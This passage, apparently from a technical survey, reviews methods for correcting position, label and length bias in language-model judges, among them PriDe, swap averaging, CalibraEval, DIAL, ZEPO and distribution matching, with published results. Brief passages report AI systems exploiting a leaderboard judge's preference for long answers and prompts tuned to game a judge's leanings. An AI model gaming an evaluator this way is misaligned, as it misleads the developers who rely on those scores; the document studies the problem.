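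They also tested whether the leaning came from the options' positions or their letters. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied with the letter of the correct option, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across letters. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" might label the first option, only reduced this to 5.1, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. Much of this model's apparent preference for a position was therefore a preference for a letter, but other models kept a clear position bias without the letters.

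### Averaging over both orders

A developer who can afford two calls per pair doesn't need a shared prior. If p₁ is the probability of the first slot when x is there, and p₂ is the probability of the first slot when y is there, the average probability for x is

(p₁ + 1 − p₂) / 2.

In the example, this is (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%. The judge chooses x whenever p₁ is greater than p₂, which is exactly when Q is greater than 1 in PriDe's equations. So if both methods use both orders of a pair, they always pick the same answer, even though they give it different probabilities (55% and 60% here). They can disagree only on pairs where PriDe uses a prior from other items.

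Averaging also removes any doubt about the target, because the marginal and the base rate over the two presentations are both exactly 50%. But the method needs the judge's probabilities. If the judge returns only a letter, a pair whose verdict flips with the order averages to a tie, and the developer can't tell which answer the judge slightly preferred.

Zheng and colleagues compared PriDe with the four-option version of averaging, which rotates the options so that each appears once in every position. They tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, not on pairs of responses. For MMLU, they counted what happened to each prediction that changed:

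| Model | Method | Predictions changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | PriDe | 4.0% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 24.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Averaging | 15.1% | 43.1% | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-30B | PriDe | 11.8% | 31.4% | 25.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama-30B | Averaging | 24.6% | 40.8% | 24.2% | 35.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | PriDe | 9.7% | 31.8% | 30.3% | 37.9% |
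| Llama-2-70B | Averaging | 17.3% | 44.0% | 28.9% | 27.1% |

The last three columns are shares of the changed predictions. For all 20 models, both methods corrected more errors than they introduced, but PriDe's margin was small. Excluding swaps between two wrong answers, only 51% to 55% of PriDe's changes in these three models were improvements. For Llama-2-70B, that works out to a gain of about 0.15 percentage points on the questions that PriDe corrected with the shared prior. With averaging, 60% to 63% of such changes were improvements, and Llama-2-70B gained 2.6 points.

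PriDe mostly changed predictions the model was unsure of. Where PriDe changed GPT-3.5-turbo's original choice, the model had given that choice an average probability of 46%, compared with 86% over all questions. These are the right predictions to question, but an unsure model also has little information about which option should replace its first choice. Averaging combines four answers to each question, which Zheng and colleagues compare to consulting several experts, so some of its extra accuracy may come from the extra answers rather than from removing the bias.

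PriDe also did not always reduce the imbalance. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the spread in accuracy across the four letters grew from 4.1 to 5.7 points, while overall accuracy rose from 64.0% to 64.3%.

### Learning the correction from swapped prompts

PriDe assumes that the leaning and the content multiply. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, replace this formula with a curve g that turns each observed probability into a corrected one. They fit the curve to pairs that the judge sees in three arrangements:

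- s₀ is the probability of "A" when A labels x and x comes first.
- s₁ is the probability of "A" when A still labels x but x comes second.
- s₂ is the probability of "A" when A labels y and y comes first.

For a judge that responds only to content, the first two should be equal, and the first and third should add up to 1. CalibraEval looks for the curve that minimises the following quantity, summed over all pairs:

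[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².

The first two terms penalise inconsistency, but a useless curve that turns every probability into 0.5 makes both zero. The third term prevents this by rewarding a gap between the probabilities for the two answers. With λ = 0.5, the setting in the experiments, a constant 0.5 scores zero, while corrected values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 score −0.5 × 0.8² = −0.32, which is better. Values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 score the same, so the third term rewards a clear preference whether or not it is for the better answer.

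The curve g is restricted so that a higher observed probability for a letter can never become a lower corrected one, which protects against arbitrary reversals. The procedure sorts all the observed probabilities and assigns a positive step to each. The value of g at any point is the sum of the steps up to that point, divided by the sum of all steps. An optimisation procedure adjusts the step sizes, and a further fit extends the curve to probabilities that did not occur in the sample.

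Because the curve only rises, it crosses 50% at a single point, so CalibraEval affects the final verdicts by moving the cut-off, as the earlier methods do. A more flexible curve can give a better cut-off and better probabilities, but it can't distinguish a mistake from a correct verdict with the same probability.

Li and colleagues tested this on actual judging tasks from RewardBench, MT-Bench (without the ties) and PreferenceBench, another set of pairs with a designated better response. They averaged accuracy over swapped positions and letters.

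| Judge | Benchmark | No correction | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RewardBench | 65.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | 67.1% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | PreferenceBench | 83.4% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen-14B | RewardBench | 63.1% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen-14B | MT-Bench | 65.6% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen-14B | PreferenceBench | 80.7% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | RewardBench | 65.3% | 66.4% | 67.1% |
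| GPT-3.5-turbo | MT-Bench | 72.7% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | PreferenceBench | 85.6% | 85.7% | 86.0% |

CalibraEval raised accuracy in all nine cases, by 1.8 points on average. PriDe raised it by 1.0 point on average and lowered it slightly in two cases. The changes in bias were much larger. For GPT-3.5-turbo on RewardBench, the spread in accuracy between the two letters fell from 16.8 to 5.5 points, while overall accuracy rose by less than two points.

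Two other comparisons show more plainly that a judge can become less biased without becoming much more accurate. For Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench, the spread was 11.6 points with PriDe and 5.2 with CalibraEval, but accuracy was identical. When Li and colleagues fitted the curve for GPT-3.5-turbo without the term for swapped positions, the spread on RewardBench still fell by over a third, from 16.8 to 10.3 points, but accuracy rose only from 65.27% to 65.33%.

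### A ranking model with an order term

Developers often use pairwise verdicts to rank a set of models, so they need a method that combines many comparisons. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between two scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a separate order effect b for each judge:

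log-odds that the judge prefers i to j = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, and sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second.

A positive b means that the judge favours the first slot. If the same pair appears in both orders, adding and subtracting the two log-odds separates b from the difference in scores, just as in PriDe. The scores also link different pairs, so b can be estimable even if no pair appears twice. Suppose a judge compares x with y, y with z and z with x, and the first-named competitor always comes first. Adding the three log-odds gives

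(s_x − s_y + b) + (s_y − s_z + b) + (s_z − s_x + b) = 3b.

When a pair is judged in both orders, the scores cancel and leave only the order effect. This is impossible if every comparison sets a new model against the same baseline and the baseline always comes first. A high win rate for the baseline could then mean that it is good or that the judge prefers the first answer. More comparisons of the same kind will not resolve the question, but swapping the order of even one pair would, given enough verdicts on that pair.

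It might seem simpler to average the two orders first and then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, but Cai and colleagues show that the averages generally don't fit one. Take a judge with b = 2 and three competitors whose scores are one unit apart:

| Score difference | Preferred when first | Preferred when second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |
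| 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

In a Bradley-Terry ranking, log-odds add up along the scale, so two steps of 0.45 should make 0.90. Averaging gives 1.05 for the top and bottom competitors, which means the top one wins 74% of the time. A ranking that fits the neighbouring pairs would predict 71%. This distortion affects the scores and predicted win rates, but averaging still identifies the stronger competitor in each pair here, which is enough for a developer who only wants individual verdicts.

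Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models on three benchmarks with human preferences: Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. The judges saw every comparison in both orders. To test the order term, the researchers took five order-sensitive judges and discarded swapped presentations until only 5% of the comparisons appeared in reverse. A pooled ranking that ignored order and judge identity then predicted held-out human choices much less accurately. Its accuracy fell further when they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. The rankings with an order term remained stable.

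This experiment provides little evidence about single verdicts. The scores belong to the competing models (20, 6 and 5 on the three benchmarks), so the fitted ranking gives the same prediction for a given pair of models on every question. Cai and colleagues measured how well the ranking predicted human choices overall and how closely it matched the human ranking, but not how many individual judgments the correction fixed.

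### Disagreement that swapping cannot remove

The order term captures only preferences that reverse when the answers trade places. A judge that favors long answers will favor them in either position, so this preference remains in the scores, as does a preference for a certain style or a mistaken belief about the facts. Swapping the answers cannot separate these effects from real quality, because they stay with each answer when its position changes.

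For this reason, DIAL has a second stage, which extracts the ranking that the judges share and uses human comparisons to set how strongly to rely on it. One version keeps the shared ranking fixed, while another lets the human data change it, using a weight selected by how well the fit predicts held-out human comparisons.

The appeal of the fixed version is that it needs few labels. Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone means estimating 19 free scores, whereas scaling an existing ranking means estimating one number. Cai and colleagues derive when the shortcut pays. For large samples, its expected error is lower if

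human comparisons × loss from the mismatch < (N − 1 − d)/2,

where N is the number of models and d is the number of quantities left to estimate. The loss is the extra prediction error per comparison that remains even with the best possible scaling. With 20 models and one quantity, the right-hand side is 9. At 300 human comparisons, the shortcut wins if the mismatch costs less than 0.03 per comparison. At 3,000, it has to cost less than 0.003. A fixed disagreement with humans therefore becomes the main source of error as the human sample grows.

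The experiments on Chatbot Arena followed this pattern. With all 21 judges, both versions matched the held-out human ranking well from small numbers of labels. Rankings from human data alone could not always be computed with fewer than 800 comparisons, since a model that wins all of its few comparisons gets an infinite score. With only 2,000 machine judgments, adding human labels hardly improved the fixed version but moved the adaptive version towards the human ranking. Both versions included the order correction, so it could not account for the gain from human labels.

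Human labels can also correct biases that differ between kinds of pairs. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* compares that approach with several of the methods described here.

### Accuracy and consistency in newer models

Judges that score one response at a time have order effects too, because the prompt has to list the possible scores in some order and may also include worked examples. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied such effects in the related task of placing a text on an ordered scale. They had ten recent models rate the sentiment of 200 film-review sentences from "very negative" to "very positive".

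The researchers first reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", and converted the answers back to the original scale. This changed between 8.5% of ratings (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Moving the worked examples had larger effects in some models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.5% of ratings changed across three placements, and putting the examples after the sentence lowered its accuracy by 26 points.

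They then varied one feature at a time in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and measured accuracy and the share of ratings that changed when the numbering was reversed. These results cover up to five datasets, with three sets of worked examples.

| Change | Accuracy | Ratings changed by reversing the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words instead of numbers as labels | +1.3 points | +59.5 points |
| No description of the scale | −3.7 | +48.8 |
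| No worked examples | +7.1 | +6.9 |
| Reasoning switched on | +3.1 | +9.4 |
| Three categories instead of five | +25.0 | −16.3 |
| Two categories instead of five | +43.9 | −17.3 |

Only a shorter scale consistently improved both accuracy and stability, and it did so by making the task easier. Several other changes made the model's ratings more accurate but less stable. Someone who chose a prompt by its accuracy with the labels in one order could easily end up with ratings that depend heavily on that order.

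The older corrections did not solve this problem. On Qwen3-8B, PriDe raised accuracy by 0.9 points but also raised the share of changed ratings by 0.7. Contextual Calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed ratings by 3.3. Averaging over the two label orders lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. It produces one combined rating, so there is no share of changed ratings to compare.

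Reformulating the task to rely on comparisons within a list worked better, reducing the share of changed ratings by 18.1 points while lowering accuracy by 0.7 points. But a more direct way of asking for a ranked list lowered accuracy by 27.6 points, so the benefit depended on the particular formulation. Prompt settings also transferred poorly between models. The combination that Wang and colleagues selected for stable labels on Qwen3-8B produced more label-order changes on two of three other models and fewer on the third.

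## Choosing a judge's instructions by how evenly its verdicts split

The wording of a prompt can push a judge towards the first or second answer, so a developer can also correct a skewed judge by rewording its instructions. *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZEPO, a method that automates this. A language model writes many versions of the instructions, the judge tries each version on unlabelled pairs of answers, and ZEPO keeps the one whose verdicts come closest to an even split. Zhou and Wan also worked on Batch Calibration, which moves the judge's cut-off instead of changing the prompt.

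### The objective and the search

Suppose the judge chooses among J options, and let pⱼ be the share of its verdicts that go to option j under instruction I. ZEPO looks for the instruction with the highest value of

fairness(I) = −(1/J) Σ |1/J − pⱼ|.

With two options, this score is −|p − 1/2|, where p is the share of "A" verdicts. The best value is 0 and the worst is −0.5. The researchers' original instruction for comparing the fluency of two summaries scored −0.417, which means that about 92% of the verdicts went to one slot. ZEPO's replacement scored −0.018, a split of about 52 to 48, although the two instructions mean nearly the same thing.

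The search goes as follows:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo writes five paraphrases of the current instruction.
2. The judge compares the unlabelled pairs under each paraphrase.
3. The paraphrase with the most even split becomes the current instruction.
4. The cycle repeats, for five rounds in all.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, the search used 2,400 comparisons for each of the 25 paraphrases, or 60,000 judge calls in total, but no labels. The target of an even split depends on ordering each pair at random, so that the better summary is equally likely to come first or second.

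### Results on two small models

Zhou and colleagues first gave Llama-3 8B a set of paraphrased instructions and plotted its agreement with humans against its share of "A" verdicts. The points closely followed an inverted curve that peaked near 50%. To measure agreement, they ranked the texts using the judge's pairwise verdicts and calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the human one. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical. Because this measure compares rankings, the results don't show how many individual verdicts ZEPO corrected.

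The main experiment compared ZEPO with the original instructions on SummEval, on a second set of news summaries called News Room, and on a dialogue set called TopicalChat. These are averages over the three or four criteria in each set:

| Judge | Test set | Original instructions | ZEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | News Room | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | SummEval | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | TopicalChat | 0.18 | 0.22 |
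| Llama-3 8B | News Room | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 8B | SummEval | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3 8B | TopicalChat | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Across the two summary sets, the average rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B. Some of these gains only made up for very low starting scores. On SummEval, ZEPO brought the pairwise judges to about the level the same models reached by scoring one summary at a time (0.27 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Llama-3 8B).

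Averaging over both display orders worked better than ZEPO on every criterion in the one comparison that the researchers published, with Llama-3 8B on News Room:

| Criterion | Original | ZEPO | Swap averaging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
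| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

ZEPO added 0.08 to the average on its own but only 0.03 on top of swap averaging, so most of its benefit seems to have come from reducing position bias. Llama-3 8B had a lot of position bias, as Feng and colleagues found it inconsistent on 76% of pairs. ZEPO can still take fewer calls than swap averaging on a large job. Its search took 21,000 calls on News Room, but afterwards the judge needs one call per pair instead of two.

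### Why the curve peaks at an even split

When the first answer is better in half of the pairs, a judge's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − |p − 1/2|, where p is the share of its verdicts that favor the first answer. The judge that gave 92% of its fluency verdicts to one slot could be right on at most 58% of pairs. If every verdict goes to the same slot, accuracy must be exactly 50%, whatever the instruction. A judge with some skill must do better than that somewhere between the two extremes, so one would expect a hill-shaped curve of accuracy against p. These limits apply to accuracy, not to rank correlation, but a judge that nearly always picks the same slot also gives little information for a ranking.

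In a simple model, the judge forms a noisy impression of how much better the first answer is than the second. The impression averages +0.5 when the first answer is better and −0.5 when the second is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The judge picks the first answer whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Share of "first" verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 96% | 53% |
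| −1 | 81% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 19% | 62% |
| 2 | 4% | 53% |

If rewording the prompt only moves the cut-off, choosing the most even split finds the best wording. But rewording can also change how well the judge tells good answers from bad ones. If the two averages were +1 and −1, accuracy at a cut-off of 0 would be 84%, and if both were 0, it would be 50%. ZEPO's objective gives these three judges the same score because they all split their verdicts evenly.

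This second effect appears to be large. When Zhou and colleagues applied swap averaging to Llama-3 8B's coherence judgments on SummEval, the splits moved much closer to 50%, but the correlation with humans still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on the paraphrase. That range is as wide as the gain from ZEPO without averaging, which raised the correlation on the same criterion from 0.24 to 0.40.

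The researchers saw a similar curve in the averaged results and concluded that fairer preferences still went with better judgments. But it's hard to know what the remaining imbalance measured. Once a verdict combines both orders, a text's position should no longer affect it, so the share of "A" verdicts should depend mostly on which texts happened to be labeled A.

### Bad judges with even splits

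If every pair appears in both orders, a judge that always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score from ZEPO and has perfect swap consistency. Its accuracy depends entirely on how often the longer answer is the better one. *AlpacaEval*, an automatic leaderboard for chatbots, includes a comparison of this rule with the majority preference of human annotators on about 650 instructions. The rule agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a judge based on GPT-4 and 65.7% for a single human.

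Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built a set of human preferences in which the longer response wins exactly half the time. The same rule scored 50.8% on this set, with the same even split and the same consistency.

A judge that flipped a coin would also score well. Over 2,400 comparisons, its split would typically differ from 50% by about 0.8 percentage points, for a score of −0.008. The instructions that ZEPO selected have published scores between −0.0003 and −0.018.

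A second term in the objective can catch some coin-flippers. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) selects the prompt with the highest mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Entropy measures uncertainty, and for two options it runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50–50). The first term rewards balance and the second penalises doubt about individual items. For judges that see every pair in both orders, the measures compare as follows:

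| Judge | ZEPO's score | Swap consistency | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 50% on every pair and tosses a coin | About 0 | About 50% | 0 bits |
| Always picks the first answer, with certainty | −0.5 | 0% | 0 bits |
| Always picks the longer answer, with certainty | 0 | 100% | 1 bit |

The rule that picks the longer answer gets the top score on all three. The 2022 paper found a strong correlation between mutual information and accuracy on ordinary language tasks, but warns that a high value doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Zhou and colleagues left mutual information out of their comparison of label-free criteria. In that comparison, confidence alone predicted agreement with humans poorly. The average log-odds from Batch Calibration predicted it better, but not as well as how evenly the verdicts split.

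Other methods use the answers to individual items instead of totals. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) describes one that pools the answers from all candidate prompts and keeps the prompt that agrees most often with the pooled answer. This would reject a prompt that made the judge answer at random, but if most of the prompts lead the judge to favour longer responses, the pooled answer will favour them too.

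ZEPO can also reject a good prompt. Suppose a test always shows a new system's answer first, and that answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. A prompt that produced 100 correct verdicts would score −0.3. ZEPO would instead select a prompt whose verdicts split evenly, which would produce at least 30 errors.

An earlier version of JudgeSense put the correct answer first in every pair, as RewardBench's standard loading script does. On pairs ordered this way, a perfect judge would get the lowest possible ZEPO score. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn that version of JudgeSense, and the new one shows each pair in both orders.

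### Selecting for a correlate of accuracy

The split of the verdicts predicts accuracy among ordinary paraphrases because position bias causes many of the errors. This connection weakens as selection proceeds. Moving from a 92–8 split to 60–40 raises the highest possible accuracy from 58% to 90%. Moving from 52–48 to 50–50 raises it by only two points, and chance alone shifts the split by about a point in 2,400 comparisons. Late in the search, ZEPO is therefore choosing among nearly balanced prompts by differences in the split that hardly matter, although those prompts may still differ a lot in how well they make the judge compare texts.

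A more powerful search could make this worse by finding instructions that produce an even split without any judging, such as "pick the longer answer". ZEPO has some protection against this because GPT-3.5-turbo is only allowed to paraphrase an instruction that a person wrote. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining their objective with more advanced search algorithms, which would remove this protection if they could change the criterion as well as the wording.

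AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because the humans in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. This became a problem when AlpacaEval was later used as a leaderboard. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AI systems could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed.

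Tuning prompts to win a judge's approval can also mislead. Elganayni (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for models that answer legal questions, with either Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge providing feedback. The tuned prompts beat the human-designed baseline, but the ones tuned with the stricter judge fitted its particular criteria and transferred less well than the ones tuned with the more lenient judge.

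*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes another way to choose prompts without labels, in which a judge compares the outputs of competing prompts. The method outperformed other label-free methods on two benchmarks. It can help a developer who already trusts the judge, but using it to choose the judge's own instructions would require a second judge, whose instructions would also have to be chosen.

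### Evidence from newer judges

No replication of ZEPO on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. Related measurements suggest that the method would have less to correct on newer models. The original instructions published by Zhou and colleagues produced splits 22 to 42 percentage points from even. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, the median was 4.5 points and the largest was 19. A split 4.5 points from even limits accuracy to at most 95.5%, well above these judges' 79% to 85% agreement with humans.

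Evenness also only weakly predicted which of these judges agreed best with humans. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts were only 1.3 points from an even split, but it had the lowest chance-corrected agreement on MT-Bench, while DeepSeek V3.2's were 9.4 points off and it had the third highest. Over all 21 judges, the rank correlation between evenness and corrected agreement is 0.15.

On JudgeBench, the same calculation using the splits from MT-Bench gives 0.61. This relation is much stronger, but it may only reflect that more capable models tend to be both more accurate and less biased. Neither figure measures the effect of rewording a single judge's prompt.

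*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found a larger skew in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which preferred the second answer over 60% of the time, while humans split almost exactly in half. It still agreed with humans about 70% of the time, much like the study's two other judges, which had smaller skews. A 60% share requires disagreement with humans on only 10% of pairs, so most of the model's disagreements must have some other explanation.

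A total can also be even because biases in opposite directions cancel out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly different from an even split. But 24 of the 29 questions showed significant position bias when tested individually.

Rewording may have less effect on newer pairwise judges as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges two wordings of the same instruction and compared the resulting disagreements with those between identical runs. On average, rewording lowered agreement by an extra 4.5 points when the judges chose between two responses and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. The median share of "A" verdicts was already between 50% and 52% on both tasks. The study did not test whether the more balanced wording in each pair was also more accurate, which a replication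 of ZEPO would need to do.

A developer who has human labels can compare judge prompts directly. *PromptOps* (2026) measures judge prompts by their agreement with human annotations, and recommends comparing the result with how often the annotators agree with one another. The developer could save the labels for the prompts that remain after swap averaging, since a nearly even split no longer helps to choose among them.

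## Matching a judge's scores to a target distribution

A judge that scores responses one at a time can deviate from a target distribution in more ways than a judge that picks a winner. Its average can be too high, its scores can bunch together, or it can avoid the ends of the scale. A developer who has human scores from similar items can correct all these errors at once, without knowing how a human would score any particular item.

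### Shifting, stretching and quantile mapping

The simplest correction shifts the judge's scores to the human average and stretches them to the human spread:

corrected score = human mean + (judge's score − judge's mean) × (human standard deviation / judge's standard deviation).

*Quantile mapping* matches the whole histogram by replacing each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. Suppose a judge gives five summaries the scores 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.5, and the target histogram has one human score at each value from 1 to 5. Three of the judge's five scores are at or below 4.0, and three of the five human scores are at or below 3, so 4.0 becomes 3.

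| Summary | Human score | Judge's score | Shifted and stretched | Quantile-mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | | 2.37 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Both corrections reduce the error to about a third or less of its original size, even though neither uses the pairing of summaries with human scores. Stretching pushes E above the top of the scale, which cannot happen with quantile mapping.

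The judge put A below B and C below D, while the human raters put them the other way round. Both corrections keep the judge's order, so the same eight of the ten possible pairs of summaries are in the right order before and after. Any strictly increasing map preserves the order of the scores, so the rank correlation with the human scores, 0.8 here, can't change either. Isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve to labelled items, can merge neighbouring scores but can't reverse them.

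Matching the human spread can even make the scores less accurate. Suppose the judge has the right average, its standard deviation is k times the human standard deviation σ, and its correlation with the human scores is r. Its mean squared error is

σ²(1 + k² − 2kr),

which is smallest when k = r. The most accurate spread is therefore narrower than the human one unless the judge is perfect. For the judge in the example, r is 0.84, so matching the human spread costs little (an error of 0.64 instead of 0.59). For a judge with r = 0.1, the error is 0.99σ² at the best spread and 1.8σ² at the human spread. Stretching this judge's scores would make its histogram look more human and its individual scores worse.

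Tied scores are also a problem, because if a judge gives a 4 to 60 items out of 100, no function of the score can spread those 60 items over several human scores. Splitting them at random would add differences unrelated to quality. A better way is to use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the judge's most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied for 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, and the weighted averages had 72% accuracy on those pairs. Across several models and formats, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These models are now old, but the result shows that a judge's probabilities for a single item can contain information that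 its top score leaves out.

### The pool and the item

A "human distribution" can be either the histogram of all human scores for all items or the spread of opinions about a single item, which requires several people to rate that item.

Suppose ten people rate two replies. In one case, everyone gives the first reply a 5 and the second a 1. In another, each reply gets five 5s and five 1s. Both cases produce the same pooled histogram of ten 5s and ten 1s, although the raters agree completely in the first and are evenly divided in the second. A judge can therefore match this histogram without distinguishing between the two cases.

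If every item has the same number of raters, the pooled histogram is the average of the distributions for the individual items, so a judge that matches the human ratings on every item also matches the pool. But a judge could also match the pool without matching every item, by giving the pooled distribution as its answer each time, just as the climatological forecaster gives the same forecast every day.

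*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of scorer as the zero point of a scale for judges. The scorer ignores the item and draws each score at random, according to how often human raters used that score overall. A judge scores 1 if it agrees with individual raters as closely as they agree with each other. Matching the pooled histogram perfectly is therefore not enough to score above 0.

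### Training on the ratings of each item

Most training for judges uses one label per item, usually the most common human answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, train a judge to reproduce the whole distribution of answers instead, a method they call Distribution Alignment. If p is the share of human raters who chose each answer and q is the judge's probability for it, their main measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

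KL = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

For example, suppose three of five raters say one sentence implies another, and two say it doesn't. A judge that gives the majority answer a probability of 99% has a divergence of 1.18. A judge that gives it 70% has a divergence of 0.02, although both judges pick the same answer.

The training objective combines this divergence with a conventional penalty for missing the most common answer. In the experiments, a weight of about 0.8 on the divergence worked best. Five raters give only a rough estimate of what people think, since each rater accounts for 20 percentage points. The method therefore trains the judge on whichever distribution close to the raters' distribution the judge fits worst.

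Chen and colleagues tested two small models on two sets of sentence pairs (SNLI and MNLI), SummEval's ratings of summaries, and MT-Bench. Accuracy here is how often the judge's most likely answer matches the most common human answer.

| Model | Test set | KL, trained on the top answer | KL, trained on the distribution | Accuracy, top answer | Accuracy, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SNLI | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
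| Qwen2.5-7B | MNLI | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SummEval | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SNLI | 0.75 | 0.32 | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MNLI | 0.66 | 0.26 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SummEval | 0.59 | 0.51 | 45.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 0.82 | 0.72 | 61.4% | 63.6% |

The divergence fell in all eight cases, by more than half on the sentence pairs, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average. The judges became much better at predicting how divided people were, but only slightly better at predicting which answer most of them preferred. How divided people are is still information about individual items, and it's useful to a developer who wants to send contested items to a human. This information is expensive to collect, because most datasets have only one human rating per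 item. Even in MT-Bench, some pairs may have a single vote, which makes their "distribution" just a label.

### Using the judge's own repeated votes

A judge can also produce a distribution for each item by answering the same question several times. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) does this for pairwise comparisons in which the judge may declare a tie. The spread of these votes reflects the judge's uncertainty, not disagreement among people, so the method needs a small labelled sample to learn how to interpret a given spread.

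Suppose the judge votes n times on a pair, with a votes for the first answer, b for the second and c for a tie. The method calculates

- the margin, s = ½ log((a + 1)/(b + 1))
- the evidence for a tie, t = log((c + 1)/(n + 1)).

It then gives the first answer, the second answer and a tie probabilities proportional to exp(βs), exp(−βs) and exp(η + γt), respectively. It sets β, η and γ using the labelled sample. The final verdict minimises the expected error, counting a tie as halfway between the two answers, so an answer wins only if its probability is above 50%.

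With β = 1, η = 1.6 and γ = 0.5, a vote of 11 to 1 gives the leading answer a probability of 58%, so it wins. A vote of 7 to 4 with one tie gives the leading answer only 32%, and the verdict becomes a tie. A majority vote would pick the leading answer in both cases.

Dadkhahi and colleagues used 5% of the items in each test for calibration, which was about 50 pairs in most cases. With 12 votes per pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method was more accurate than majority voting on all eight tasks, by 5 to 14 points. For two of the tasks they also published the counts behind the accuracy figures:

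| | Factuality, majority vote | Factuality, calibrated | Chinese–English translation, majority vote | Chinese–English translation, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are ties | 6% | 69% | 49% | 33% |
| Labels that are ties | 53% | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| Correct when the label is a tie | 8% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Correct when one answer is better | 81% | 34% | 49% | 60% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 55% | 54% | 60% |

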